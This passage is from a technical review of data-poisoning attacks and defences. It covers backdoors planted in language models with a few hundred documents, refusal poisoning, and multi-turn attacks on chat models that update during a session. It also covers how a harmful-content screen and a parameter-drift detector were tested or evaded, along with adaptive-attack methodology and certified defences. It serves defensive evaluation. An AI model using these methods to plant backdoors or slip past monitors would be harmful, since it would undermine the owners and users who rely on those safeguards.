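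Loss filtering relies here on models learning honest examples faster than poisoned ones. It failed when Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested it against poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. In one of their demonstrations, poison making up 1% of the data caused a medical chatbot to refuse 23% of questions from patients of one ethnic group.

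Al Mamun and colleagues applied the loss filter to 10,000 training examples, of which 1% were poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated only 48% of the poisoned examples, so the poisoned share rose slightly, from 1% to 1.04%. They suggest that the model fitted the poison easily because safety training had already taught it to refuse harmful requests, and the poison only had to extend refusal to new questions. However, they mainly study an attacker who publishes an already poisoned model component, and they tested the data filter only as an additional check.

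### Why a small share of poison is little comfort

A large supply of honest text mostly does not stop poison that gets past the gate from planting a backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

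Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got similar results.

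If an attack needs $k$ accepted examples and the gate catches a share $t$ of the poison, the attacker has to submit about

$$\frac{k}{1-t}$$

If $k = 250$ poisoned examples must pass the filter, an attacker has to submit about 410 when the filter catches 39% of them and 5,000 when it catches 95%. For a service that receives a million inputs, 5,000 is only 0.5%. Limiting the number of examples accepted from each user may therefore be more useful than keeping the overall poisoned share low, provided the attacker cannot easily create new accounts.

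These results seem to conflict with those for Phantom Transfer, which depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, probably because the attacks teach different things. Clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to contradict what the model has learned about it. A general preference affects ordinary answers, so training on ordinary clean answers can weaken it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reviews earlier cases of this, including one in which replacing a quarter of the data with examples from an unbiased model nearly eliminated subliminal learning. In the paper's own experiments, however, adding clean data sometimes strengthened the effect of a fixed set of poisoned examples. A tester should therefore vary the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately.

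Souly and colleagues found the near-constant number in tests of narrow backdoors, but more complex behaviour may require more poison. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors. The researchers did not show that a backdoor planted in initial training survives the later training that companies use to make a model safe and helpful.

### Models that update after each query

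Unlike fine-tuning, learning during a conversation gives a model's owner no time to inspect the data before training. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chat system that gives each conversation its own *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters. After answering a query, the system updates the adapter to lower the perplexity of that query. It uses the updated adapter for the next answer and deletes it when the conversation ends.

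The system gives each query a weight based on its log-perplexity $s_t$:

$$w_t = \begin{cases}\lambda\,e^{\,s_t-\tau} & \text{if } s_t>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant and $\tau$ is a threshold. Like the malware system of Yang and colleagues, it therefore does the opposite of a familiarity gate and learns most from the inputs it predicts worst. With $\tau = 3$, it learns only from queries with a perplexity above 20. At most 2% of the attack queries fell below this limit. A familiarity gate with the same threshold would have rejected nearly all of them, but Feng and colleagues did not test one or report how many honest queries it would reject.

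The attacker sends 12 queries on one subject, which begin harmlessly and gradually become more harmful. The system learns from the first 11, and the attack succeeds if the system gives a substantially harmful answer to the last. A conversation like this can make a model less likely to refuse even if its parameters never change, so Feng and colleagues isolated the effect of learning by sending the same queries to matched sessions with and without updates. They used 100 harmful goals and four open-weight models.

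The table shows success measured in two ways. The first uses *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token. The second uses ten random answers to the final query and counts a success if at least one was harmful.

| Model | Greedy, no updates | Greedy, updates | Best of ten, no updates | Best of ten, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
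| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |
| Average | 34.25% | 47.25% | 43.75% | 66.00% |

Updates raised the average success rate by 13.00 percentage points to 47.25% under greedy decoding, and by 22.25 points to 66.00% with ten attempts. Most of the success came from the conversation itself, but measuring success only with updates would have made all of it look like the result of learning.

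The matched sessions diverge because an updated model gives different answers along the way, and those answers become part of the conversation. Feng and colleagues separated the effect of the parameter changes from that of the conversation by asking Qwen3-8B the final question with no earlier conversation. The original model gave a harmful answer to 5% of these questions in ten attempts and the adapted model to 35%, so the parameter changes alone made harmful answers more common.

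The effect depended on what the model learned from. In another test, the model answered the same attack queries but updated on different text. Harmless text on the same subject, harmful text on another subject and unrelated harmless text all removed most of the increase. A first-order calculation helps to explain this. If $\Delta\phi_t$ is the change in the adapter after query $t$, the log-probability of a harmful answer $y$ to the last query changes by about

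$$\sum_{t=1}^{11} \Delta\phi_t \cdot \nabla_\phi \log p(y)$$

An update helps the attacker only if it makes the particular answer the attacker wants more likely, which updates on closely related harmful text tend to do. This also explains why the damage was narrow. When given no earlier conversation, an adapted model gave harmful greedy answers to 8% of the final requests from its own session, but to only 2.1% of those from other sessions.

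Shuffling the first 11 queries lowered the attack's success both with and without updates. It had less effect on the gain from updates, which was still 16 to 26 points with ten attempts.

### Two safeguards with opposite results

Feng and colleagues first screened each query with Qwen3Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It flagged all 100 attack streams before the final request, on average at about the seventh query, which is better than any of the filters did against Phantom Transfer. But Qwen3Guard detects harmful queries, while an out-of-distribution gate detects unfamiliar ones. A query can have either property without the other, so Qwen3Guard's success is no evidence that an out-of-distribution gate would work. A content screen also has little to detect in Phantom Transfer's harmless short answers.

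Feng and colleagues also made no attempt to avoid the screen. They wrote all the queries before the test and did not change them in response to it, so the result does not show how well the screen would work against an adaptive attack. An attacker who disguised the harmful content might get past the screen, but might also lose the benefit of the updates. Two other multi-turn attacks, whose early queries avoid openly harmful requests, did not consistently benefit from the updates. Neither was designed to exploit learning, however, so a disguised attack designed to do so might still benefit.

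Feng and colleagues do not report how often the screen interrupts honest conversations. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless queries, it would interrupt about 10% of honest conversations that are 11 queries long. They stopped the conversation at the first flag. A system that only skipped the flagged query would keep the changes from earlier queries.

The second safeguard watches the parameters instead of the text. It comes from *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, where it caught every attack in a held-out test with at most 2% false positives. The provider keeps 100 harmful requests with the openings of harmful answers. After an update, it measures how far the perplexity of each answer has fallen, and divides the average fall $\bar D$ by the standard deviation $S_D$:

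$$d = \frac{\bar D}{S_D}$$

On Qwen3-8B, the detector raises an alarm if $d$ exceeds 0.77. It flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, including the 73 that succeeded. The detector tests for a general shift towards harmful answers, but this attack mostly affects one request. If one answer's perplexity falls by 10 and the other 99 stay the same, $\bar D$ is 0.1 and $S_D$ is 1, so $d$ is only 0.1. If perplexity falls by 1 on average across the 100 answers, with the same standard deviation, $d$ is 1.

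Checking every update separately did not help. With the original threshold, the detector flagged 80% of the attack sessions but also 81% of 400 honest conversations. With a threshold chosen to limit false positives to 2%, it flagged none of the attack sessions and none of the honest conversations. The attack evaded the detector even though it was not designed to. The detector had earlier succeeded against attacks that trained the model on several harmful examples with the beginnings of answers, but its developers had not tested it against adaptive attacks.

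### Fine-tuning, session updates and deployed products

The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. Researchers have planted preferences and backdoors in commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and common filters have missed most of the poison in several attacks. But in all of these studies, the researchers added the poison to the training sets themselves, rather than submitting text as ordinary users and waiting for a company to select, filter and train on it. Furukawa and Oprea's test with chatbot-written answers comes closest to testing that route, but it was a simulation and the effect was weaker.

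The evidence on session updates comes from four fairly small models in the researchers' own system. The attacker gets a harmful answer in their own conversation, and the damage ends when the adapter is discarded. Other users would face a risk only if the owner kept the adapter or combined updates from several conversations. Feng and colleagues did not test either case. Such a test would need to compare the answers other users receive from matched versions of the system with and without the attacker's updates.

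No study here attacked a public chat product that learns from its users' queries. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* reports that no dedicated test-time training service was available, so the study used Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, instead. When the attack supplied harmful requests with the beginnings of answers, GPT-OSS 120B answered every test request harmfully at least once in ten attempts. The attack never succeeded when the model trained only on the request it was about to answer, as it might in a chat product.

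## Judging whether a test was adaptive enough

Several defences described so far passed one test and failed the next, usually because the second attacker knew how the defence worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after seeing the complete defence, and limits this attacker only by the stated threat model. But a badly designed adaptive attack can fail against a weak defence, and the published result then looks the same as it would for a strong one. Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from evasion, where they have spent about ten years retesting one another's defences.

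### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. One method trained a second network to detect altered images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the images from an attack aimed only at the classifier. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 13% larger.

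Another method closely resembled an out-of-distribution gate. It compared an image's internal features with those of training examples from the predicted class and rejected images whose features fell where those examples were sparse. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the images produced by an attack that ignored the detector scored as more typical than the originals. The detector did better on digits, where the attacker had to make alterations almost twice as large, enough for people to begin to notice them.

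By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Existing techniques were good enough to do this, but the original testers had used them badly.

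The situation has improved only partly since then. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that training on attacked inputs remains effective in tests, but scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tests of poisoning defences are less mature. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defence evaluations, criticises them for relying on weak threat models and simple datasets, and for often omitting an adaptive attacker. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) also finds few studies of defences against adaptive attackers in federated learning.

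### How adaptive tests go wrong

Some tests use attacks designed to fool only the model, so the detector needs to catch only their side effects. One detector from 2019 added random noise to an image and checked how much the classifier's scores changed. It flagged ordinary attacks, which either stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer, or make the classifier unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and altered the attack image until the classifier gave both the same scores. The detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to 17%, and to zero once they also averaged over the noise.

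Other tests include the detector but optimize the wrong objective. A 2020 defence used one detector per class and checked each image with the detector for its predicted class. Its developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. The detector with that score was not always the one that would check the image. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, so that the classifier and the relevant detector would agree. At a false positive rate of 5%, the share of images the defence handled correctly fell from 30% to 11%.

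An attack with the right goal can still fail if it has no useful gradient to follow. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of a network and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input made the output jump. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack when they combined it with training on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of each image and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

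Finally, the search may be too weak. The developers' own attacks on that defence stopped after 20 to 40 steps. Another team combined four goals in one formula without weighting them properly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the formula with a search along the line between an honest image and a confidently misclassified one, and found images that passed every check. One of Carlini and Wagner's own attacks was also too weak at first. The detector caught 60% of the images, but after they changed the formula, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

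### What carries over to poisoning

All of these errors also occur in tests of poisoning. For example, the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried did not account for the filters. Weak optimisation is a greater danger here because checking each candidate set of poison takes a new training run. Testers therefore tend to optimise a substitute that is easier to compute, such as the gate's score or the distance between features, which may be only weakly related to what the model learns.

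Matching an honest input's features and scores works well for evasion but can produce ineffective poison. Evasion only requires that the detector accept an input and the classifier get it wrong, whereas a poisoned input must still cause a harmful update after it is accepted. If the model already predicts the input's label with confidence, the update will be small.

Limits on how much an attacker can alter an input often don't apply to poisoning either. They make sense for an evader who has to disguise a particular image, but a poisoner who creates inputs from scratch can submit anything that the system and its gate accept.

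*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running several attacks and counting the best one for each image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, an evader who can use both succeeds every time. But a poisoner has to commit to one set of inputs before training, so the tester should report the result for the best complete set. The tester should choose that set in trial runs and measure it in new ones, so that a lucky run does not decide the result.

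### When a detection claim is too good

A tester can sometimes recognise a doubtful result without running an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a link between detection and classification. Suppose a detector accepts an unaltered input $x$ and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects an input and correctly classifies every version within $\epsilon/2$.

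The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered input $\hat x$ and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any input $x'$ that the detector accepts, and uses the label of $x'$. At least one such input exists, because the honest original is that close. Whichever one the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

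$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the detector's guarantee covers $x'$ and its label is correct.

Tramèr used this result to check published claims. If a detector has a false positive rate FPR, misses a share FNR of the altered inputs and misclassifies a share $R$ of honest ones, it handles at least

$$1 - (\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + R)$$

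of inputs correctly. One detector for CIFAR-10 reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for alterations of up to 4 units, which gives 56%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier that is right at least 56% of the time for alterations of up to 2 units. The best known classifier at the time managed 10%.

Tramèr checked fourteen detectors, and the reported results for twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Such a classifier would need no extra training data, and a lack of data seemed to limit progress more than a lack of computing power. The detectors' developers had either made a breakthrough in classification without noticing or tested with attacks that were too weak, and most had used only fixed attacks.

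A detector can pass this check and still be broken. The detector that added noise to images was reported to handle at least 66% of inputs correctly. That looked plausible because it was below the 79% that existing classifiers achieved at half the distance, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the detector's detection rate to zero.

The theorem's construction does not produce a usable classifier, because searching every nearby input is infeasible with a neural network. The theorem also does not prove that strong detectors are impossible, since Tramèr leaves open whether extra computation could make classifiers more robust.

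For a gated learner, the theorem's focus on evasion matters more. The theorem treats an altered input as harmless if the detector classifies it correctly, but a clean-label poison can be classified correctly and still do damage once the model trains on it. Poison also doesn't have to be close to any honest input, and refitting the gate changes the detector that the guarantee describes. A tester can use the theorem to question a gate's claims about slightly altered inputs, but the theorem puts no limit on poisoning.

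### TraceGuard's adaptive tests

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive attacks on a filter for collections of images paired with text. They trained models with and without the filter, using three random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. This design makes the results unusually informative, including where an attack went wrong.

TraceGuard examines a whole collection before training. It uses fixed public networks to find, for example, image-text pairs with similar images but different texts, and it counts recurring phrases. It then removes examples that rank as suspicious on several measures. Li and colleagues reason that a small set of poison has to push the model repeatedly in the same direction, which should leave shared patterns even when each pair looks normal. In 19 attack tests, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and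 5.4% of the clean examples.

In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew how TraceGuard worked and modified three existing attacks. One modification replaced a repeated phrase with two, four or eight alternative wordings. Another made small changes to the images so that their neighbours would better match the neighbours of their texts. The third did both. The table shows results for two of the attacks, BadCLIP++ and the Text-Guided Backdoor (TGB). Success is the mean attack success rate over the three seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

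| Attack | Modification | Poison removed | Success without TraceGuard | Success with TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 100% | 87.4% ± 2.1 | 4.2% ± 1.9 |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 100% | 87.3% ± 2.2 | 9.0% ± 0.7 |
| BadCLIP++ | Images | 99.7% | 8.8% ± 6.4 | 9.4% ± 1.6 |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and four wordings | 1.0% | 8.1% ± 3.4 | 10.2% ± 4.7 |
| TGB | None | 100% | 26.5% ± 3.4 | 1.6% ± 0.3 |
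| TGB | Two wordings | 12.7% | 33.9% ± 18.9 | 16.5% ± 8.2 |
| TGB | Four wordings | 23.8% | 17.4% ± 4.6 | 14.3% ± 6.8 |
| TGB | Eight wordings | 29.3% | 11.5% ± 8.7 | 28.8% ± 20.3 |

TraceGuard passed a fair test against the BadCLIP++ attack with four wordings. The attack still worked without the filter, and the filter still found all the poison, so TraceGuard does not depend on one exact phrase to catch this attack.

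TraceGuard let through 99% of the poison from the attack that changed both images and wordings, but that attack succeeded only about 8% of the time even without the filter. Readers of a table that gave only the success rate with the filter on would wrongly credit TraceGuard with stopping the attack.

Li and colleagues consider this loss of strength consistent with the idea that hiding the poison weakens the attack, though they acknowledge that this does not prove every successful modification must weaken it. Changing only the images weakened the attack just as much, but TraceGuard still removed 99.7% of the poison. This suggests another explanation, that changing the images weakens the attack whether or not it hides the poison. MP-Nav, the third attack, showed a similar pattern. Changing its images cut its success rate without the filter from 94.3% to 3.9%, and TraceGuard still removed 75%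 of the poison.

The image changes may have damaged the part of each image that made the attack work. The attacker optimised agreement between neighbours and the match between each image and the target text, but not the behaviour of the trained model. An attack that optimised all three might hide the poison while weakening the attack less. Until someone tries this, the BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav results are weak evidence that TraceGuard can resist changes to images.

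The TGB results are more worrying for a defender. With two wordings, TraceGuard missed 87% of the poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Without the filter, the attack's average success rate was no lower than before.

### Variation between training runs

TraceGuard examines the data before training, so its detection failure on TGB does not depend on the training seed, although the amount of damage does. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, if the results roughly follow a bell curve. For TGB with two wordings and no filter, the true mean could lie anywhere between zero and about 81%, so the rise from 26.5% to 33.9% does not show that changing the wording strengthened the attack.

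The apparent benefit of filtering is equally uncertain. TraceGuard seems to halve the success of the two-wording attack, but it removed 12.7% of the poison and 9.9% of the clean examples, so the poisoned share of the data hardly changed. It seems to more than double the success of the eight-wording attack, even though it removed a much larger share of the poison than of the clean data. Differences between runs could explain both results.

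An owner who trains a model only once also needs to know how much the results vary between runs. Suppose an attack succeeds 15%, 34% and 53% of the time in three runs. The mean is 34% and the standard deviation is 19 points, close to the TGB result, but an owner who gets the third run has a model on which the trigger works more than half the time. Testers should publish each run's result and add runs when the spread is as large as the difference they want to measure.

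### A procedure for testing a gated learner

These examples suggest a test in which the attacker has to both pass the gate and harm the learner, which is the attacker's two-level problem again. If the deployed system refits its gate, the tester has to refit it too, on data that include the poison.

Before attacking the gate, the tester should switch it off and find an attack that works on the learner alone. If the attack fails even when the attacker supplies half the data, the code or the objective is probably wrong, and running the attack with the gate on will reveal nothing about the gate. Tramèr and colleagues reasoned similarly about evasion tests, where they took it as a sign of a weak attack if it failed even with unreasonably large changes to the input.

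The tester can then bring in the gate by searching for a set of poisoned inputs $P$ that maximises

$$A\big(\hat\theta(P)\big) - \lambda \sum_{x\in P} \max\big(0,\; s_P(x)-\tau_P\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta(P)$ is the model trained on the data that the gate accepts, $A$ is the attack's success after training, $s_P$ and $\tau_P$ are the gate's score and threshold after any refit, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the gate accepts an input, so the attacker has no reason to make that input look more ordinary. Carlini and Wagner used a penalty of this kind against the feature-density detector, starting from images that already fooled the classifier. The tester should try many values of $\lambda$, because a large value can make the poison harmless and a small one can produce poison that the gate rejects. An attacker who can easily send many inputs can also tolerate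 some rejections, and the tester should allow for that.

Retraining the model and refitting the gate at every step of this search will usually take too much compute. The tester can search with a smaller model, a few training steps or a smoothed copy of the gate, but the final poison has to go through the real gate and training process. If the gate has no useful gradient, methods that only try inputs and compare results may work better.

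The tester should compare the attack's success with the gate on and off, using the same training seeds for both. Subtracting the two results for each seed removes some of the random variation that obscures the TGB results. The comparison also shows whether an attack failed because the gate stopped it or because it never worked.

As with the feature filters, removing most of the poison may not stop an attack, so a test has to measure the model's behaviour after training. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, Li and colleagues removed only the poison that TraceGuard had found and kept all the clean data, and the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time. Removing all the poison reduced the success rate to 1.6%.

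A comparison of attacks should hold the false positive rate fixed. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. This would have revealed the weakness of one of the ten detectors they tested, which caught 70% of altered CIFAR-10 images but rejected 40% of clean ones. The share of data that TraceGuard removes varies by collection. It ranged from 5% to 15% across the TGB tests, so the results are hard to compare. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of three collections that contained no poison and 20% of a mixed one. For a gate like this, the tester should report results both with the deployed rule and with a threshold that rejects a fixed share of separate clean inputs. After a refit, the tester has to measure that share again, because poison can move the threshold.

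The test should also vary the amount of poison. TraceGuard found none of the BadCLIP++ poison at four tested rates below 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. An attacker can adapt by sending less poison, which requires no optimisation, so the tester needs to find the smallest amount that still changes the model.

### Attackers who know more or less

Carlini and Wagner tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first does not know that a detector exists, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows the method but has to train a surrogate on different data. For a gated learner, the tester can separately vary the attacker's knowledge of the score, the threshold, the gate's reference data and the learner's current parameters.

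Tests that limit the attacker's knowledge show how much a defence depends on secrecy. Carlini and Wagner gave the feature-density detector 95% of the training data and used the other 5% to build a copy. On handwritten digits, attacks computed on the copy worked on the original with alterations no larger than before, so keeping the reference data secret would not have protected the detector. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) extended this kind of test to nine defences and measured how each fared as an attacker without access to the model's internals became stronger.

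If an attack with full knowledge does worse than one with less, as in Park and colleagues' test of the median defence, the tester should continue the informed attacker's search from the better attack.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable under the tested conditions, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is secure, because a different search or more resources might have succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues point out that someone can build a weak defence to stop any given attack. They therefore treat resistance to a standard set of attacks as a basic check and argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

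A failed attack is better evidence for a defence when there is reason to doubt that a much stronger attack exists. Tramèr and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of the defence with one detector per class to zero, but they doubted that a much stronger attack existed. The defence was simple and showed no sign of hiding the gradient that attacks follow, and their attack was simple enough to check for mistakes. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Someone testing a gate can look for similar signs by running the search longer, starting it from different poison and confirming that success rises steadily with the attacker's share of the data.

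The number of training runs also limits what a tester can conclude, especially if the attacker wants to cause one specific error, so that each run either succeeds or fails. If an attack fails in all of three independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. If it fails in all of 30 runs, the upper bound falls to about 10%, but that figure applies only to the attack the tester ran.

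## Combining a gate with limits on learning

A *certificate* is a proven upper bound on the damage that any attack within stated limits can do, so unlike a test in which one attack fails, it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. To prove one for a gated learner, the owner needs a gate that limits what an accepted input can be and a learner that limits how much each accepted input can change the model.

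For some learners, the gate alone limits the size of a step. In logistic regression, an accepted input of length at most $R$ moves the parameters by at most $\eta R$, whatever its label. A learner that predicts a number and minimises the squared error has no such limit, because its step of $\eta\,(y-\theta\cdot x)\,x$ also grows with the error. If the prediction is 2 and the attacker supplies a label of 1,000, an ordinary input moves the model 998 times as far as it would with an error of 1. Gradient clipping limits the step directly. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) argues for this kind of control instead of removing outliers, because malicious inputs with similar representations often produce very different gradients.

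### A certificate for filtering and then training

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a certificate for a linear classifier that trains on whatever a fixed filter accepts. The learner chooses the parameters with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Its loss is therefore no higher than that of any other model $\theta$, even if the attacker sends the accepted points that $\theta$ fits worst. For every $\theta$, this gives the bound

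$$U(\theta) = L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the amount of poison as a fraction of the clean data. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data alone also stays below $U$. The owner searches for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest bound. For an SVM, the result also limits the error rate, because every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1.

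Suppose the class means are eight units apart, and a slab filter accepts points within two units of their class mean along the line between the means. Every accepted point is at least two units on the correct side of the midpoint. If a classifier has its boundary at the midpoint and its hinge loss falls to zero one unit from that boundary, it has no loss on these points, so poison adds nothing to the bound, however much the attacker sends. If the means are only two units apart, an accepted point can lie one unit on the wrong side, where its loss is 2. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data can then add 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 to the bound.

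Steinhardt and colleagues combined the L2 and slab filters and gave them the true class centroids. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, and none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. On the IMDB reviews, an attack with only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have many irrelevant features, which give the attacker more room to place poison without moving the classes further apart.

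The filter gave much weaker protection when it used centroids computed from the clean and poisoned data together. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attacker puts most of the poison in one place, which pulls a class centroid towards it. This rotates the line between the centroids, and the slab with it, until the filter accepts poison far outside the original region. With at most 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets.

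An owner therefore has good reason to fit the gate once, on data that attackers cannot reach. Koh and colleagues warn that such a defence is especially vulnerable if an attacker compromises the trusted data, for example with clean-label poison that human reviewers miss.

The certificate also assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter removes no honest points that matter. The second assumption may be hard to meet. Steinhardt and colleagues plot filters with each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each rule rejects about 30% of honest inputs. Computing the certificate requires a clean dataset, which a deployed system may not have, so they recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage. The certificate does not hold for neural networks, because their training may stop at a poor solution that the attacker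 has prepared.

### Filters that examine points together

A filter can catch some attacks by comparing the accepted inputs with one another. In the earlier example with 784 features, poison placed 28 units out along one axis passed the distance gate. But with $p = 0.03/1.03$ for the poisoned share of all the data, the variance along that axis rises from 1 to

$$(1-p) + p(1-p)\times 28^2 \approx 23$$

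Chance would not produce this. Among 13,000 honest points with bell-shaped features, the largest variance in any direction is typically about 1.6.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) builds a filter on this difference. Like the spectral filter, it finds the direction in which the data vary most, but it removes points only if the variance there exceeds a threshold. It removes those that lie further out than clean data plausibly would, then repeats the process on the rest. Once the variance is below the threshold, it returns the ordinary mean of the remaining points.

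The attacker can respond by moving the poison inwards. If the filter tolerates one extra unit of variance in any direction, the same amount of poison can lie only about 6 units out, where it shifts the mean by 0.17 instead of 0.82. This limit does not grow with the number of features, as long as there is enough data to estimate the variances.

*Robust mean estimation* generalises the idea. It guarantees that the estimate's error depends on the fraction of data that is corrupted and the spread of the honest data, and little or not at all on the number of features. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes an earlier method whose error grew with $\sqrt{\log d}$ for $d$ features. The shift that can pass a distance gate grows with $\sqrt d$. For 784 features, $\sqrt{\log d}$ is about 2.6 and $\sqrt d$ is 28.

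*Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) makes the typical assumptions that honest points are independent draws from one distribution, and that the attacker can look at all of them and replace any share below one half with arbitrary points. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) sketches a version of these methods that reads each point only once, so a deployed system can use them without storing its whole stream.

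Assuming a single distribution is a problem for a system that has to follow change. If a new group of honest users supplied 3% of the inputs, at the same distance along the same axis, the covariance filter would remove those inputs too.

A reliable mean also does not guarantee a reliable model. Some methods therefore apply robust estimation to the average gradient, which determines the update. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), these methods are guaranteed to identify any single point with a large effect on the model as an outlier. Many points with small effects can still do harm together. SEVER, a defence of this type, often did worse than having no defence when faced with the stealthy regression attacks of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

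### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved a certificate that does not depend on how the poison looks or how a model learns from it. A fixed rule (a hash function) assigns each training example to one of $k$ partitions using only the example itself. The owner trains a separate model on each partition, and the models vote on every new input. Adding or deleting one example can change only one partition and therefore only one vote.

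If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, no attack that adds or deletes up to

$$\Big\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

examples can change the result, apart from a small correction for ties. With 620 votes against 300, the certificate covers 160 examples. Altering an existing example counts twice, as a deletion and an addition.

The table shows the results when the poisoned examples can contain anything. The median certificate is the attack size at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

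| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Using more partitions allows a larger certificate, up to $k/2$ with $k$ partitions, but leaves each model with fewer training examples. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate covers nine examples out of 50,000 (0.018% of the data). Even without poison, the models' vote is wrong on three images in ten.

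This drawback may be partly unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any learner can tolerate is at most proportional to $N/n$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $n$ is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples and the owner has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50 poisoned examples. If this unproven conjecture holds, partition methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

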